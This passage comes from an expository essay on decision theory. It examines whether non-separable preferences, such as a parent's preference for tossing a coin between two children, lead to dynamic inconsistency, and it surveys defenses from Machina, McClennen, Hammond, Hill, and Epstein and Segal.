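# Non-separable preferences, resolute choice and policy-level evaluation as defenses against dynamic inconsistency

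## The parent, the coin and the losing child

Under expected utility theory, the standard account in decision theory of how to choose when results are uncertain, a person values a gamble by averaging the values of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The value of one branch of the gamble therefore doesn't depend on what the other branches hold. Some people have non-separable preferences, which break this rule because the value of what happens in one branch depends on what could have happened in others. The usual charge against these people is dynamic inconsistency, which means that they make a plan and then want to drop it once part of the uncertainty resolves, even though the plan already provided for what they have learned. Economists and philosophers have defended them in several ways, for instance by arguing that a person can keep to the plan, or that the whole plan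 was the right thing to evaluate.

Much of the dispute concerns an example from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), which *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells with names. A mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat. She would split it between them if she could, but it is indivisible. She does not mind which child gets it, and she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. She tosses, and Abby wins. Ben then argues that, by his mother's own stated preferences and by what she has just done, she would be better off tossing again. She answers, "sorry kid, you had your chance".

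The answer sounds right, but Ben has described his mother's preferences correctly, and it is hard to say whether or where his reasoning goes wrong.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The family example has a precedent in welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem about how a society should rank gambles. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) outlines it as follows. If every individual and society itself rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then social utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

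Harsanyi's theorem looks like a proof of something close to utilitarianism from modest premises, although theorists still argue about how strongly it supports utilitarianism as a moral doctrine. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society should follow expected utility theory. In his example, a government has one unit of an indivisible good and two identical citizens. One policy gives the good to the first citizen, and the other picks the recipient at random with equal probabilities. If the government is indifferent about who ends up with the good, then on Harsanyi's premises it must also be indifferent between the two policies, since exactly one citizen gets the good either way. Many people would call the second policy better because it gives both citizens a fair chance.

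In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson show the disagreement by describing Diamond's case in terms of who gets the good and then in terms of chances. We can describe the treat in the same two ways. In each pair below, the first number is Abby's and the second is Ben's.

| Option | Treats if heads | Treats if tails | Chances before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
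| Give it to Ben | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Toss the coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

The mother is indifferent among all three entries in the heads column, and also among all three in the tails column. However the coin lands, she has no reason to wish she had chosen differently. She need not be indifferent overall, though, because the options differ in the last column. Indifference about which child has the treat does not commit her to indifference about how she spreads the chances of having it. Bradley and Stefánsson hold that a preference for spreading them equally is rationally permissible but not required.

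### The axiom that the mother breaks

We need a few definitions to see exactly what she has done wrong by the standard theory. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If outcomes x₁, x₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x, the lottery's expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … A mixture of two lotteries is itself a lottery, in which a chance device first settles which of the two the person will face. If the device gives lottery A with probability α and lottery C otherwise, the mixture is written αA + (1 − α)C.

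Under the independence axiom, if you prefer A to B, mixing both with the same chance of any C doesn't change that preference, and the same holds if you are indifferent between them. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* gives a reading that makes the axiom look almost undeniable. Suppose a coin toss gives you C on tails and a choice between A and B on heads, and you must say beforehand which you would take. Your answer makes no difference on tails, and on heads you face only A and B, so C seems irrelevant. Epstein and Segal add that this depends on heads and tails excluding each other. A bottle of wine may well be better with a steak, but you never receive the heads prize and the tails prize together.

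Call giving the treat to Abby A and giving it to Ben B. The conflict then takes three lines:

1. The mother finds A and B equally good.
2. By independence, ½A + ½B is as good as ½B + ½B, which is just B.
3. But she strictly prefers ½A + ½B, the toss, to B.

Line 2 treats tossing a coin with Ben's name on both faces as the same as giving Ben the treat, which few people would dispute in this case. A mother who slightly favors one child has the same problem as an indifferent one if she still ranks the toss above either outright gift. Peitler (2024) points out in *Rational Bargaining* that, for an arbitrator with one item and two claimants, the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two outright gifts, so it cannot exceed both.

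A strict preference for a mixture is stronger than a habit of tossing coins, and Peitler lists several reasons for tossing that are consistent with expected utility theory. A person who is indifferent can toss a coin to break the tie. A coin also stops a biased arbitrator from helping a favorite. And the children may care about the procedure. Ben may mind losing a toss less than being passed over, and Abby may enjoy the treat more if she knows that Ben had a chance. A public toss then produces better results than giving the treat directly to either child. Peitler suggests imagining that the arbitrator tosses in secret, and doubts that the coin would still be appealing enough to justify giving up expected utility.

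This is a fair challenge, and the usual version of the story does not meet it, because Ben watches the coin fall. A mother clearly violates the axiom if she has no bias to guard against, would toss the coin even in secret, and would give something up to do so. Not everyone will share her preference, but it is coherent enough to write down, and a well-known rule produces it.

### Ranking by the product

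Geometric aggregation ranks options by the product of the individuals' expected utilities, or equivalently by their geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. Economists call the product the Nash product, after John Nash, whose 1950 solution to the bargaining problem maximizes it. The geometric mean of two unequal numbers is always lower than their ordinary average, so the rule favors options that give the children equal prospects.

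Suppose each child has a utility of 1 with the treat and 0.25 without it. If the mother gives the treat to either Abby or Ben outright, the geometric mean of their utilities is √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. If she tosses the coin, each child has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625, so the geometric mean is also 0.625 and the toss ranks highest. Harsanyi's rule with equal weights would rank all three options equally, because the average of the two children's expected utilities is 0.625 in each case.

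A fair coin also scores higher than any weighted coin. For example, a coin weighted two to one in Abby's favor gives her an expected utility of 0.75 and the other child 0.5, and scores about 0.612.

These numbers imply a strong preference for the toss. A mother who ranks by this rule would accept up to a one-in-three risk of losing the treat in order to toss the coin. At that risk, each child has a one-third chance of the treat and an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss ranks equal to an outright gift. A mother who was indifferent between the children and maximized expected utility would accept no risk. The strength of the preference depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If going without the treat has a utility of 0.9 instead of 0.25, an outright gift scores about 0.949 and the toss 0.95, so the preference almost disappears.

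It also matters that the mother above works out each child's expected utility before combining the two. Had she first combined the children's utilities for each way the coin might land, she would have found 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than an outright gift. In the published version of their paper, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) draw the same contrast in general terms. A decision maker who averages first strictly prefers tossing the coin and then wants to revise the decision afterwards, while one who evaluates final results and then averages does neither.

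Geometric aggregation conflicts with independence for the reason the three lines show. Scott Garrabrant accepts this in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* and rejects the axiom. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms.) Epstein and Segal replace Harsanyi's social independence axiom with two other conditions. The first is a weaker form of independence. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, swapping their probabilities in a mixture makes no difference, so a one-third to two-thirds draw is as good as the reverse. The second contradicts independence by requiring a preference for tossing the coin. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but some people prefer one and others prefer the other, an even mixture is strictly better than either. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions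 imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individuals' utilities that rises with each person's utility and favors compromises. For two children, the Nash product is one such function.

### The same tree, one toss later

So far the mother has made a single choice. Ben objects after the coin has landed, so assessing his objection requires showing the order of events, which decision theorists do with a decision tree. A square, or choice node, marks a point where the person acts, and a circle, or chance node, marks a point where uncertainty resolves. A plan picks one action at every choice node that the person might reach. Dynamic consistency means carrying out, at every later node, the plan judged best at the start. Ex ante means before the uncertainty resolves, and ex post means afterwards.

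The mother's decision tree begins with a choice node where she can give the treat to Abby, give it to Ben, or toss a coin. The toss leads to a chance node, and each outcome leads to another choice node, where she can give the treat to the winner or toss again. At the start, she plans to toss once and honor the result.

Suppose that Abby has won. Her chance of the treat is 1 if their mother honors the result, and Ben's is 0. Andreoni and colleagues describe what happens if the decision maker reapplies the function she used before the draw to the chances that remain. She again arrives at half each, which only another draw can restore. In the geometric version, handing Abby the treat scores 0.5 and a new toss scores 0.625, the same two scores that led her to toss the first time.

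If Ben is right that another toss is better than giving the treat to the winner now, it will also be better after the next toss, whichever child wins, and after every toss that follows. The mother would then keep tossing forever, and neither child would get the treat.

The rule from the previous section can score the whole plans, seen from the start:

| Plan | Abby's chance | Ben's chance | Geometric mean |
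|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby outright | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss once and honor the result | ½ | ½ | 0.625 |
| Toss, and toss once more only if Ben loses | ¼ | ¾ | about 0.596 |
| Toss again after every result | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Endless tossing ranks last by the same standard the mother used to justify each toss. An outright gift to either child, which she rejected as second best, would have scored twice as much. Her mistake is to value the next toss at 0.625 at every node. That figure is correct only if she will honor the result, and she will not if she accepts Ben's reasoning.

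The third plan, one more toss and then no more, is closer to what Ben wants. At the start, that plan would have given him a three-in-four chance of winning. The mother would never have agreed to it beforehand, so if she grants it now, she departs from the plan she judged best, which is dynamic inconsistency. Refusing keeps her consistent, but she then chooses to give to Abby outright rather than toss, when a few minutes earlier she preferred the toss. Ben argues as if these were the same two options she had at the start. Machina denies that they are, because Ben has already taken the risk of losing.

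### Two questions in one complaint

Ben's protest mixes two questions. The first is whether his mother is inconsistent, which we can answer by comparing what she does at each node with her plan and with the preferences she based it on. The second is whether Ben has a complaint, which depends on what she owed him and whether he got it. Ben addresses only the first. He appeals to her preferences and never claims that the toss was rigged or that she owed him more than an even chance.

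Ben may even be the one who has changed his mind. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, remark that every parent of two or more children has seen a child turn against a fair procedure after losing by it, and they count this as dynamic inconsistency in the child. This describes Ben if he was content with the toss while the coin was in the air.

The two questions can also have opposite answers. A mother who planned to hand Abby the treat, and then did so, would be consistent, but Ben could still complain that he never had a chance. A mother who gave in and tossed again for Ben alone would have abandoned her plan, but Abby would have the grievance, because she won a fair toss and now has to win another.

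## What the charge of inconsistency assumes

Ben's complaint is an instance of an argument economists have used against everyone who violates the independence axiom. According to this argument, any such person will abandon her own best plan in some decision tree. The argument depends on three premises, and most defenses of the mother reject one of them.

### The proof in a two-stage tree

The premises are:

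- Reduction: a person treats a lottery over lotteries as equal in value to the single lottery with the multiplied-out probabilities.
- Consequentialism: her choice at a node depends only on what can still happen from there on. (The ethical doctrine of the same name, which judges acts by their results, is a different thing.)
- Dynamic consistency: at every later node, she carries out the plan she judged best at the start.

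Now take a decision tree that begins with a chance node. With probability α the person gets lottery q and has nothing to decide. Otherwise she reaches a choice node, where she takes either lottery r or lottery s. She has two possible plans, "take r if I get there" and "take s if I get there". Suppose she would strictly prefer r to s if she were offered the choice with no chance event before it.

1. At the choice node, only r or s can still happen, exactly as on the ordinary day. By consequentialism, she takes r.
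2. She would not carry out a plan to take s, so by dynamic consistency that plan cannot have been a best plan at the start. The plan to take r ranked higher.
3. The plan to take r is a two-stage lottery, which yields q with probability α and r otherwise. By reduction, it is worth the same as αq + (1 − α)r, and the plan to take s is worth the same as αq + (1 − α)s. So she prefers αq + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)s.

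The last line is the independence axiom, since q could be any lottery and α any probability strictly between 0 and 1. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) states the full theorem: if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy reduction and consequentialism, then dynamic consistency holds if and only if independence does. Anyone who violates independence must therefore give up at least one of the three premises, but the theorem does not determine which one.

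Ben's request fits this tree. Let α be one half and let q be giving Ben the treat, which happens on tails. On heads his mother reaches a choice node, where r is a new toss and s is giving the treat to Abby. On an ordinary day she prefers a toss to an outright gift, so consequentialism requires her to toss again. Dynamic consistency then requires her to have preferred that plan from the start. Reduction implies that the plan is worth the same as a single draw that gives Abby a one-quarter chance and Ben three quarters, so she must prefer that draw to an even one, which she does not.

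The mother fairly clearly rejects consequentialism. Etchart-Vincent reads "you had your chance" as an open refusal of it, because the mother takes the earlier toss into account. The mother seems to accept reduction. A good reason for her not to toss again is that a second toss would turn even chances into a quarter and three quarters, which she can only work out by multiplying probabilities across the two tosses.

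Whether the mother is dynamically consistent depends on her plan, which nobody can observe. Etchart-Vincent explains that theorists instead ask what a person would choose if she had to settle everything before the uncertainty resolved. We could ask the mother to leave written instructions for a babysitter. If she would write "toss once, and the winner gets it", and she does the same when she is at home, she counts as dynamically consistent.

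### Separability before and after the toss

The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle both concern a single choice that a person makes before any uncertainty resolves. The sure-thing principle comes from Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which applies even without given probabilities. It says that if you prefer one act to another given that some event occurs, and also given that it doesn't, you should prefer it overall. Bradley and Stefánsson use a related condition, event dominance, which says that a person who finds one act at least as good in every possible event, and strictly better in some, must strictly prefer it. All three are conditions of static separability, which let a person value each part of a gamble on its own and then combine the parts.

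One of their examples shows how a preference for fair chances can violate event dominance. Adapted to the family, the example adds a third child, Cleo. The mother can give Cleo the whole treat, or toss a coin between Abby and Ben and give the winner the treat minus a crumb. Whichever way the coin lands, a whole treat for Cleo is slightly better than a smaller one for Abby or Ben. A mother who wants to spread the chances may still prefer the toss, because it gives two children a chance instead of one.

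Consequentialism separates the branches of a tree in another sense, by requiring a person who has already gone down one branch to choose as if the others had never existed. A mother who keeps tossing a coin forever satisfies this requirement at every node, even though she violates static separability each time she ranks a toss above a gift. A mother who tosses once and honors the result violates both requirements.

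The argument from trees works by turning a static violation into a dynamic one, and the standard illustration is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It concerns a draw from 100 tickets, and people face two choices:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
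| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, the two options pay the same if one of the 89 tickets wins, and the remaining eleven tickets offer the same pair of options both times. Suppose someone with these preferences learns whether the winning ticket is one of the 89 before she chooses. If it is not, she faces a million for certain or a ten-in-eleven chance of five million, whichever choice she started with. Under consequentialism, she must pick the same option in both cases, so in one of them she departs from what she would have chosen in advance.

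### Other versions of the theorem

Peter Hammond gave the argument its best-known form in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He considers decision trees in which some chance events have known probabilities and others do not, and he imposes two conditions. The first, consistency in subtrees, requires a person to choose in the rest of a tree as she would if it were the whole tree. The second requires the results she chooses to depend only on which results were available, not on the tree's structure. Hammond shows that these conditions imply a preference ordering that satisfies independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity gives expected utility.

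Hammond uses "consequentialism" only for the condition about the structure of the tree, so the word has a different meaning in his theorem than in the proof above. His condition on subtrees plays the same role as step 1. His consequentialism plays the same role as steps 2 and 3, since it requires a person to end up with the same lottery whether she commits before a chance event or decides after it. Much of the later literature uses the narrower meaning, and readers who move between the two can easily mistake a criticism of one for a refutation of the other.

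Edward McClennen divided the premises more finely in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He lists four conditions:

- Simple reduction: if a person makes all her choices before any chance event, she ranks her plans as she ranks the lotteries they lead to.
- Normal-form and extensive-form coincidence: she ranks the plans in a tree as she would if she picked one from a list and had no further choices.
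- Separability: at any node, she chooses as she would if the tree began there.
- Dynamic consistency: she later chooses what her best plan prescribes.

These conditions imply both the independence axiom and the axiom that preferences form a complete and transitive ordering, as Lotito recounts in *Resolute Choice in interaction*. Lotito also equates McClennen's separability with what Machina calls consequentialism. McClennen laid out the conditions partly to find which one to reject. He rejected separability and argued that a person can resolve to keep to her plan.

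In the three-premise version, assuming any two premises makes the third equivalent to independence. Karni and Schmeidler showed this in 1991 for dynamic consistency, given reduction and consequentialism. According to Lapied and Toquebeuf's summary, Volij's *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries* (1994) added the other two cases. For a mother who insists on reduction and on keeping to her plans, accepting consequentialism therefore amounts to accepting independence.

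A weaker form of consequentialism might leave her some room. Machina had argued that a risk a person has run can still matter to her afterwards, perhaps through disappointment at having missed a prize. To answer this objection, Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, propose a weak consequentialism that applies only where she has no ground for disappointment. If a lottery was among the best she could get at the start, and she later faces it again with only alternatives that were also available at the start, then choosing it must still be among the best things she can do.

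They prove that, for preferences that are continuous and favor better prizes, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. It is also equivalent to being able to settle each later choice separately. For example, if two of your best plans for getting to work are to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny, then driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must be just as good. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many of the choices that expected utility theory cannot explain.

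It does not allow the mother's preferences, because she is indifferent between the two outright gifts and strictly prefers a mixture of them. She also violates weak consequentialism at the node where Ben protests. At the start, the toss was her best option and a gift to Abby was also available, and after Abby wins she faces the same two options again. Her preferences are therefore harder to defend than those in Allais's example, and disappointment cannot explain them.

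In a footnote, Gul and Lantto trace Machina's example to concerns about fairness that arise because the prize is indivisible, and suggest that such concerns are perhaps less relevant to a theory of rational behavior under uncertainty. A theory of investment may reasonably leave these concerns out, but that does not show that the mother is irrational. Gul and Lantto also come close to admitting that fairness is the sort of reason that could justify what she does.

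### What speaks for consequentialism

The obvious reason to accept consequentialism is that a choice can affect only the future, so past events seem to matter only as evidence about what will happen. People give the same reason for ignoring sunk costs.

There is also a practical reason to assume consequentialism. A consequentialist can solve a decision tree backward, settling the last choices first and then treating them as fixed. Someone who rejects consequentialism may have to compare complete plans, and Etchart-Vincent points out that there can be an enormous number of them. A tree with ten choice nodes and two options at each can have 1,024 plans, while the consequentialist solves ten small problems. But this convenience does not show that rationality requires consequentialism.

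The notation may add to its appeal. According to *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, theorists usually model decisions and games by writing utilities at the end points of the tree and assuming that these govern the person's preferences. If a theorist draws the mother's tree this way and labels each end point only with who gets the treat, the tree can't show that Ben already had a chance.

The mother can accept that the past is fixed and still think that it affects what she should do now, as a past loan affects what a borrower should do. In *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, Verbeek argues that the mother's preferences violate one of two assumptions. The first is that considerations which are irrelevant by a person's own values should not determine her choices. The second is that only the future counts. If she values fair chances for their own sake,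 the earlier toss is relevant by her values, so she violates the second assumption, which the loan example makes doubtful.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, offers a newer defense based on regret. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for more than $2,000 considers adding a radio for $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car. He then asks himself whether he would pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, and realizes that he would not and that ordering it would be a mistake. Hammond is concerned with regret over errors like this one, which a person could have foreseen, and not with bad luck or the mere feeling of regret. He calls a person's pairwise preferences "prerational" if they can explain behavior in every finite decision tree as the avoidance of predictably regrettable consequences.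 He proves that preferences are prerational only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and a version of the sure-thing principle.

The radio example is persuasive because the man wants the same thing from a radio whether or not he already owns the car. It is less clear that the mother has anything to regret. Hammond's basic preferences specify which of two consequences is regrettable regardless of how the person came to face them. On that basis, a mother who prefers a toss to a gift before the coin lands must regret making the gift afterwards. She would reply that she regrets an outright gift only if the other child has had no chance. The new defense therefore assumes what she disputes, unless Hammond counts the earlier chance as part of the consequence.

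In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma argues that whether a person with non-separable preferences fails by her own standards depends on which of her attitudes define her ends. If she values uncertain prospects for themselves, she may well change course as her prospects change, but nobody has shown that doing so serves her ends badly. If she values prospects only as means to final outcomes, changing course can be a mistake, but she can avoid it without giving up her non-separable preferences.

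Thoma thinks the more promising case for irrationality is that such a person would pay to bind herself in advance. The mother, for example, might pay the babysitter to toss the coin because she does not trust herself to stop at one toss, and she would then lose the fee for certain. But this case relies on the standard that only outcomes matter, and by that standard she could also have kept to her plan for free.

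Machina more bluntly called consequentialism "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject", in a passage that Gul and Lantto quote. Volij's theorem supports him, since consequentialism and separability are equivalent for anyone who keeps the other two premises. This does not make the argument worthless, because the premises of any valid argument jointly contain its conclusion, and a person may find a premise compelling before she sees what it implies.

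How compelling consequentialism is depends on why the agent's preferences are non-separable. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people in the Allais example have little reason to reject it. If they took the safe million because they dislike risk, they can still remove all the risk after the draw has excluded the 89 tickets, whichever tree they are in. The mother's motive is different, because the toss has already given each child a fair chance, which she would spoil by ignoring the result. Calling consequentialism a requirement of rationality for everyone assumes that nobody may rationally care about that kind of fairness, and this does beg the question against her.

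### Refusing free information

Critics also object that people with non-separable preferences sometimes turn down free information. An expected utility maximizer never has a reason to do this, because she can ignore what she learns and act as she would have without it.

Suppose the mother can toss the coin only once and has not yet said which side stands for which child. A neighbor offers to tell her how the coin lands before she assigns the sides. She should refuse, because once she knows that it landed heads, assigning heads to Abby amounts to choosing to give Abby the treat, and she cannot make herself forget the result. If she ranks by the geometric rule, she would even accept some risk of losing the treat to avoid hearing the result.

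For the same reason, she prefers to assign the sides of the coin before she sees it land rather than after. An expected utility maximizer who was indifferent between the children would not care about the order.

Bradley and Stefánsson reply that we should expect both kinds of behavior from someone who wants chances spread evenly. A coin can spread chances only among people who do not yet know how it will land. If the wish is permissible, so is protecting the means to fulfill it, and using the protective behavior as evidence against the wish would "beg the question". They credit the economist Marciano Siniscalchi with the observation that "information aversion" is a misleading name, since the person avoids information where it would interfere with her goal and has no dislike of information as such.

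This reply seems right, within limits. Although the behavior looks bad when described in general terms, it looks quite ordinary in this case. The mother is not ignoring anything about her children. She can still want to know whether Ben has already had a treat today, because that bears on who should get this one, whereas how the coin lands does not. But the reply depends on her preference being permissible. It removes a supposed extra objection to that preference without giving it any new support.

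### Which contingencies did the person plan for?

In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) accepts both consequentialism and dynamic consistency but argues that theorists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly. Hill is concerned with ambiguity, or uncertainty where the probabilities are unknown.

In his example, an investor is considering a company that is testing a drug. She knows that the chance of regular performance is one third, but nothing about how the other two thirds divide between good and bad performance. She would rather bet on "regular" than on "good", because she knows the odds of the first bet. She would also rather bet on "good or bad" than on "regular or bad", because she knows the odds of "good or bad" are two thirds. Many people share these preferences, which are a form of the Ellsberg paradox and together violate the sure-thing principle.

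In the usual argument against her, she later learns that the performance was not bad. Both decisions are then between "regular" and "good". Under consequentialism she must choose the same way in each, so she departs from one of her original preferences.

Hill objects that this argument works only if the investor expected the company to report only whether performance was bad. She might also have thought that it could report nothing. Then she was planning for more than one situation, and she could prefer "regular or bad" after hearing that performance was not bad and "good or bad" after hearing nothing. Her original preference for "good or bad" agrees with one of these later preferences, and dynamic consistency does not require it to agree with both. People plan for the contingencies they have in mind, so Hill wants to test dynamic consistency on the tree the investor envisages, which he calls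 her subjective tree.

He backs this with two results. First, for any set of two or more contingencies a person envisages, some preferences that violate expected utility satisfy both consequentialism and the corrected form of dynamic consistency. Second, if she expects exactly the reports in the theorist's tree, dynamic consistency requires her beliefs to have a special structure, which never produces the investor's pair of preferences in this example. A critic therefore has to show both that she holds the two preferences and that she had the critic's tree in mind.

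Hill makes a similar argument about free information. He shows that a person of this kind turns information down only when accepting it would compromise other information she expected to receive. The information then has an opportunity cost, so it is not really free.

This is a good answer for the investor, but it doesn't help the mother much. She knows that the coin will land heads or tails, knows the odds, and has a plan for each result. The theorist's tree matches how she sees her decision, so Ben's argument still applies. She would also lose something different by learning the result too early, because she would lose the use of the coin rather than some other piece of information.

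### Which premise each defense drops

A person who rejects reduction accepts only the first two steps of the proof. Those steps show only that a two-stage lottery improves when a better lottery replaces one of its prizes. This is the compound independence axiom, and Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, cites evidence that people seem to satisfy it even though they do not always satisfy reduction. Etchart-Vincent classes sophisticated choosers, who plan around their own later changes of mind, as giving up dynamic consistency. They carry out the plan they adopt, but that plan may not be the one they judged best.

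| Defense | Premise it drops |
|---|---|
| Chances already taken still count (Machina) | Consequentialism |
| Resolute choice (McClennen) | Consequentialism, under the name of separability |
| Sophisticated choice | Dynamic consistency |
| Stage-by-stage evaluation (Segal) | Reduction |
| The fair chance is part of the outcome | None; with outcomes described this way, the mother need not violate independence |
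| Policy-level evaluation and updateless choice | Consequentialism |
| Subjective trees (Hill) | None; dynamic consistency applies to the contingencies the person envisages |

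## Chances already taken as part of the present choice

Machina answers Ben by counting the first toss as part of the present choice. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he argues that for a person with non-separable preferences, a risk that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed (or 'borne')", but is still relevant. A man who has eaten lunch and turns down a second one has not changed his tastes, because he preferred one lunch to two all along. The mother likewise preferred one toss to a toss with a second chance for Ben, and the toss she has already made counts.

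### A rule for choosing partway through

Let V(p) be the value that a person gives to lottery p at the start. Suppose she had a probability α of facing lottery q, and q did not come about. Consequentialism would have her rank her remaining options by V, as on any other day. Machina would have her rank them by a new function, which Epstein and Segal write as

V*(p) = V(αq + (1 − α)p).

She puts each remaining option back into the gamble it came from and values the whole gamble. In the mother's case, α is one half and q is giving Ben the treat. With the geometric rule and the earlier utilities of 1 and 0.25, giving Abby the treat after heads completes an even gamble and scores 0.625. Tossing again scores about 0.596, and giving the treat to Ben scores 0.5, because he would then have got it however the coin landed. So although the mother didn't mind before the toss which child got the treat,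 she now strictly prefers that Abby get it.

This rule can never overturn the original plan. Suppose she can choose r or s if q does not come about. She compares V(αq + (1 − α)r) with V(αq + (1 − α)s) both at the start and at the later node. If the tree has other choice nodes, q includes whatever she planned to do there. Changing course at one node then means adopting a different plan for the whole tree, which cannot score higher than the original if the original was the best one.

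For an expected utility maximizer, V(αq + (1 − α)p) equals αV(q) + (1 − α)V(p). The lost lottery adds the same amount to every option, so she can ignore it. Machina's rule therefore agrees with consequentialism in her case.

Lotito shows that the rule also covers the Allais preferences. Someone who learns that none of the 89 tickets has won takes the safe million if those tickets would have paid a million, and gambles on five million if they would have paid nothing. Her choice over the remaining eleven tickets differs between the two trees, but she keeps to her plan in both. Lotito regards this behavior as substantially equivalent to McClennen's resolute choice, though Machina formalizes it differently.

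The case is harder if the mother slightly favors one child. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, point out that she may then have to do something after the toss that she would never choose on its own. Suppose Ben's utility with the treat is only 0.9. An outright gift scores 0.5 if it goes to Abby and about 0.474 if it goes to Ben, while the toss scores about 0.599. If the coin lands tails, a consequentialist mother who would not toss again gives the treat to Abby anyway. Under Machina's rule, the mother gives it to Ben, because that completes the toss and scores 0.599, whereas switching to Abby would turn the whole procedure into an outright gift, which scores 0.5.

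Machina's argument works for any V, and Dekel and colleagues describe his conclusion as the view that dynamic consistency places no restrictions on preferences. Even a mother who cared about fair chances only on Tuesdays could follow his rule. The rule therefore shows that people with non-separable preferences can be consistent, but not that their preferences are sensible. Dekel and colleagues also give an example of a game in which the rule conflicts with backward induction, the method of predicting the last moves first, because a player's last move can depend on branches that nobody took.

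A reason to count past chances has to come from what the person cares about, such as fairness. Trautmann and Wakker turn the family example into a game in which a chance device awards a whole pie to one of two people, with equal probability. One of them, the responder, can accept or reject the award, and if she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the other person wins. A responder who dislikes unequal results has a reason to reject the award, and she loses nothing by doing so. But if she looks at expected shares, she will see that accepting every award gives each person half a pie, while accepting only when she wins still gives her half but leaves the other person with none. Her past chance of winning makes it fair for her to accept the award now and get nothing, which is how the mother would like Ben to see it.

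Epstein and Segal find the case for Machina's rule much stronger for a society than for an individual gambler. This seems right, because a society that gave someone a fair chance has done at least part of what it owed that person, while a gambler who failed to win a prize has nothing from having had the chance.

### A welfare function that favors the coin

Epstein and Segal work out the rule for a society whose members follow expected utility theory individually. Stated exactly, their conditions on how society ranks lotteries, the last two of which replace Harsanyi's independence axiom, are:

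- Strong Pareto: if everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers p, society does too.
- Continuity: tiny changes in probabilities do not reverse a strict preference.
- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between p and q, then αp + (1 − α)q is as good as (1 − α)p + αq.
- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between p and q, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, then ½p + ½q is strictly better than p.

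Mixture symmetry follows from the idea that a society indifferent between p and q has judged that the claims of the people who want p balance the claims of those who want q. Preferring a two-thirds chance of p to a two-thirds chance of q would contradict this judgment. Given strong Pareto and continuity, mixture symmetry and randomization preference are together equivalent to the requirement that if society is indifferent between two lotteries and some individual is not, the even mixture is better than every other mixture of the two.

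Let uᵢ be person i's expected utility. The theorem is that society's ranking satisfies all four conditions if and only if a quadratic function represents it:

W(u) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

where W rises with each person's utility and is strictly quasi-concave. This means that if two different distributions of utility are equally good, the distribution halfway between them is better than either.

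Half of the proof is short. For any quadratic W and any two distributions u and v,

W(αu + (1 − α)v) − W((1 − α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)[W(u) − W(v)].

If u and v are equally good, the right side is zero, so mixture symmetry holds. Randomization preference follows from quasi-concavity. The other half, that only a quadratic function satisfies the conditions, is harder to prove. Epstein and Segal derive it from their earlier work with Soo Hong Chew.

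If society treats everyone alike, a natural version of the function is

W(u) = A Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ, with A at least 0 and less than 1.

Up to a constant factor, this is the square of average utility minus a multiple of the variance. The parameter A therefore sets the size of the penalty for inequality in people's prospects. As A approaches 1, the penalty disappears and the ranking becomes utilitarian. With two people and A equal to 0, the function is twice the Nash product.

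This agreement with the Nash product doesn't extend to three children. The product of three utilities is cubic and violates mixture symmetry. For example, the utilities (1, 1, 1) and (4, ½, ½) both have a product of 1, but a mixture of the two has a product of about 1.33 with one-third weight on the equal distribution and about 1.39 with two-thirds. A mother of three who ranks by the geometric mean can still use Machina's rule, but her ranking doesn't satisfy Epstein and Segal's axioms.

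### Why Ben now counts for less

Putting a quadratic W into Machina's rule produces another quadratic function. The coefficients aᵢⱼ stay the same, and each bᵢ becomes

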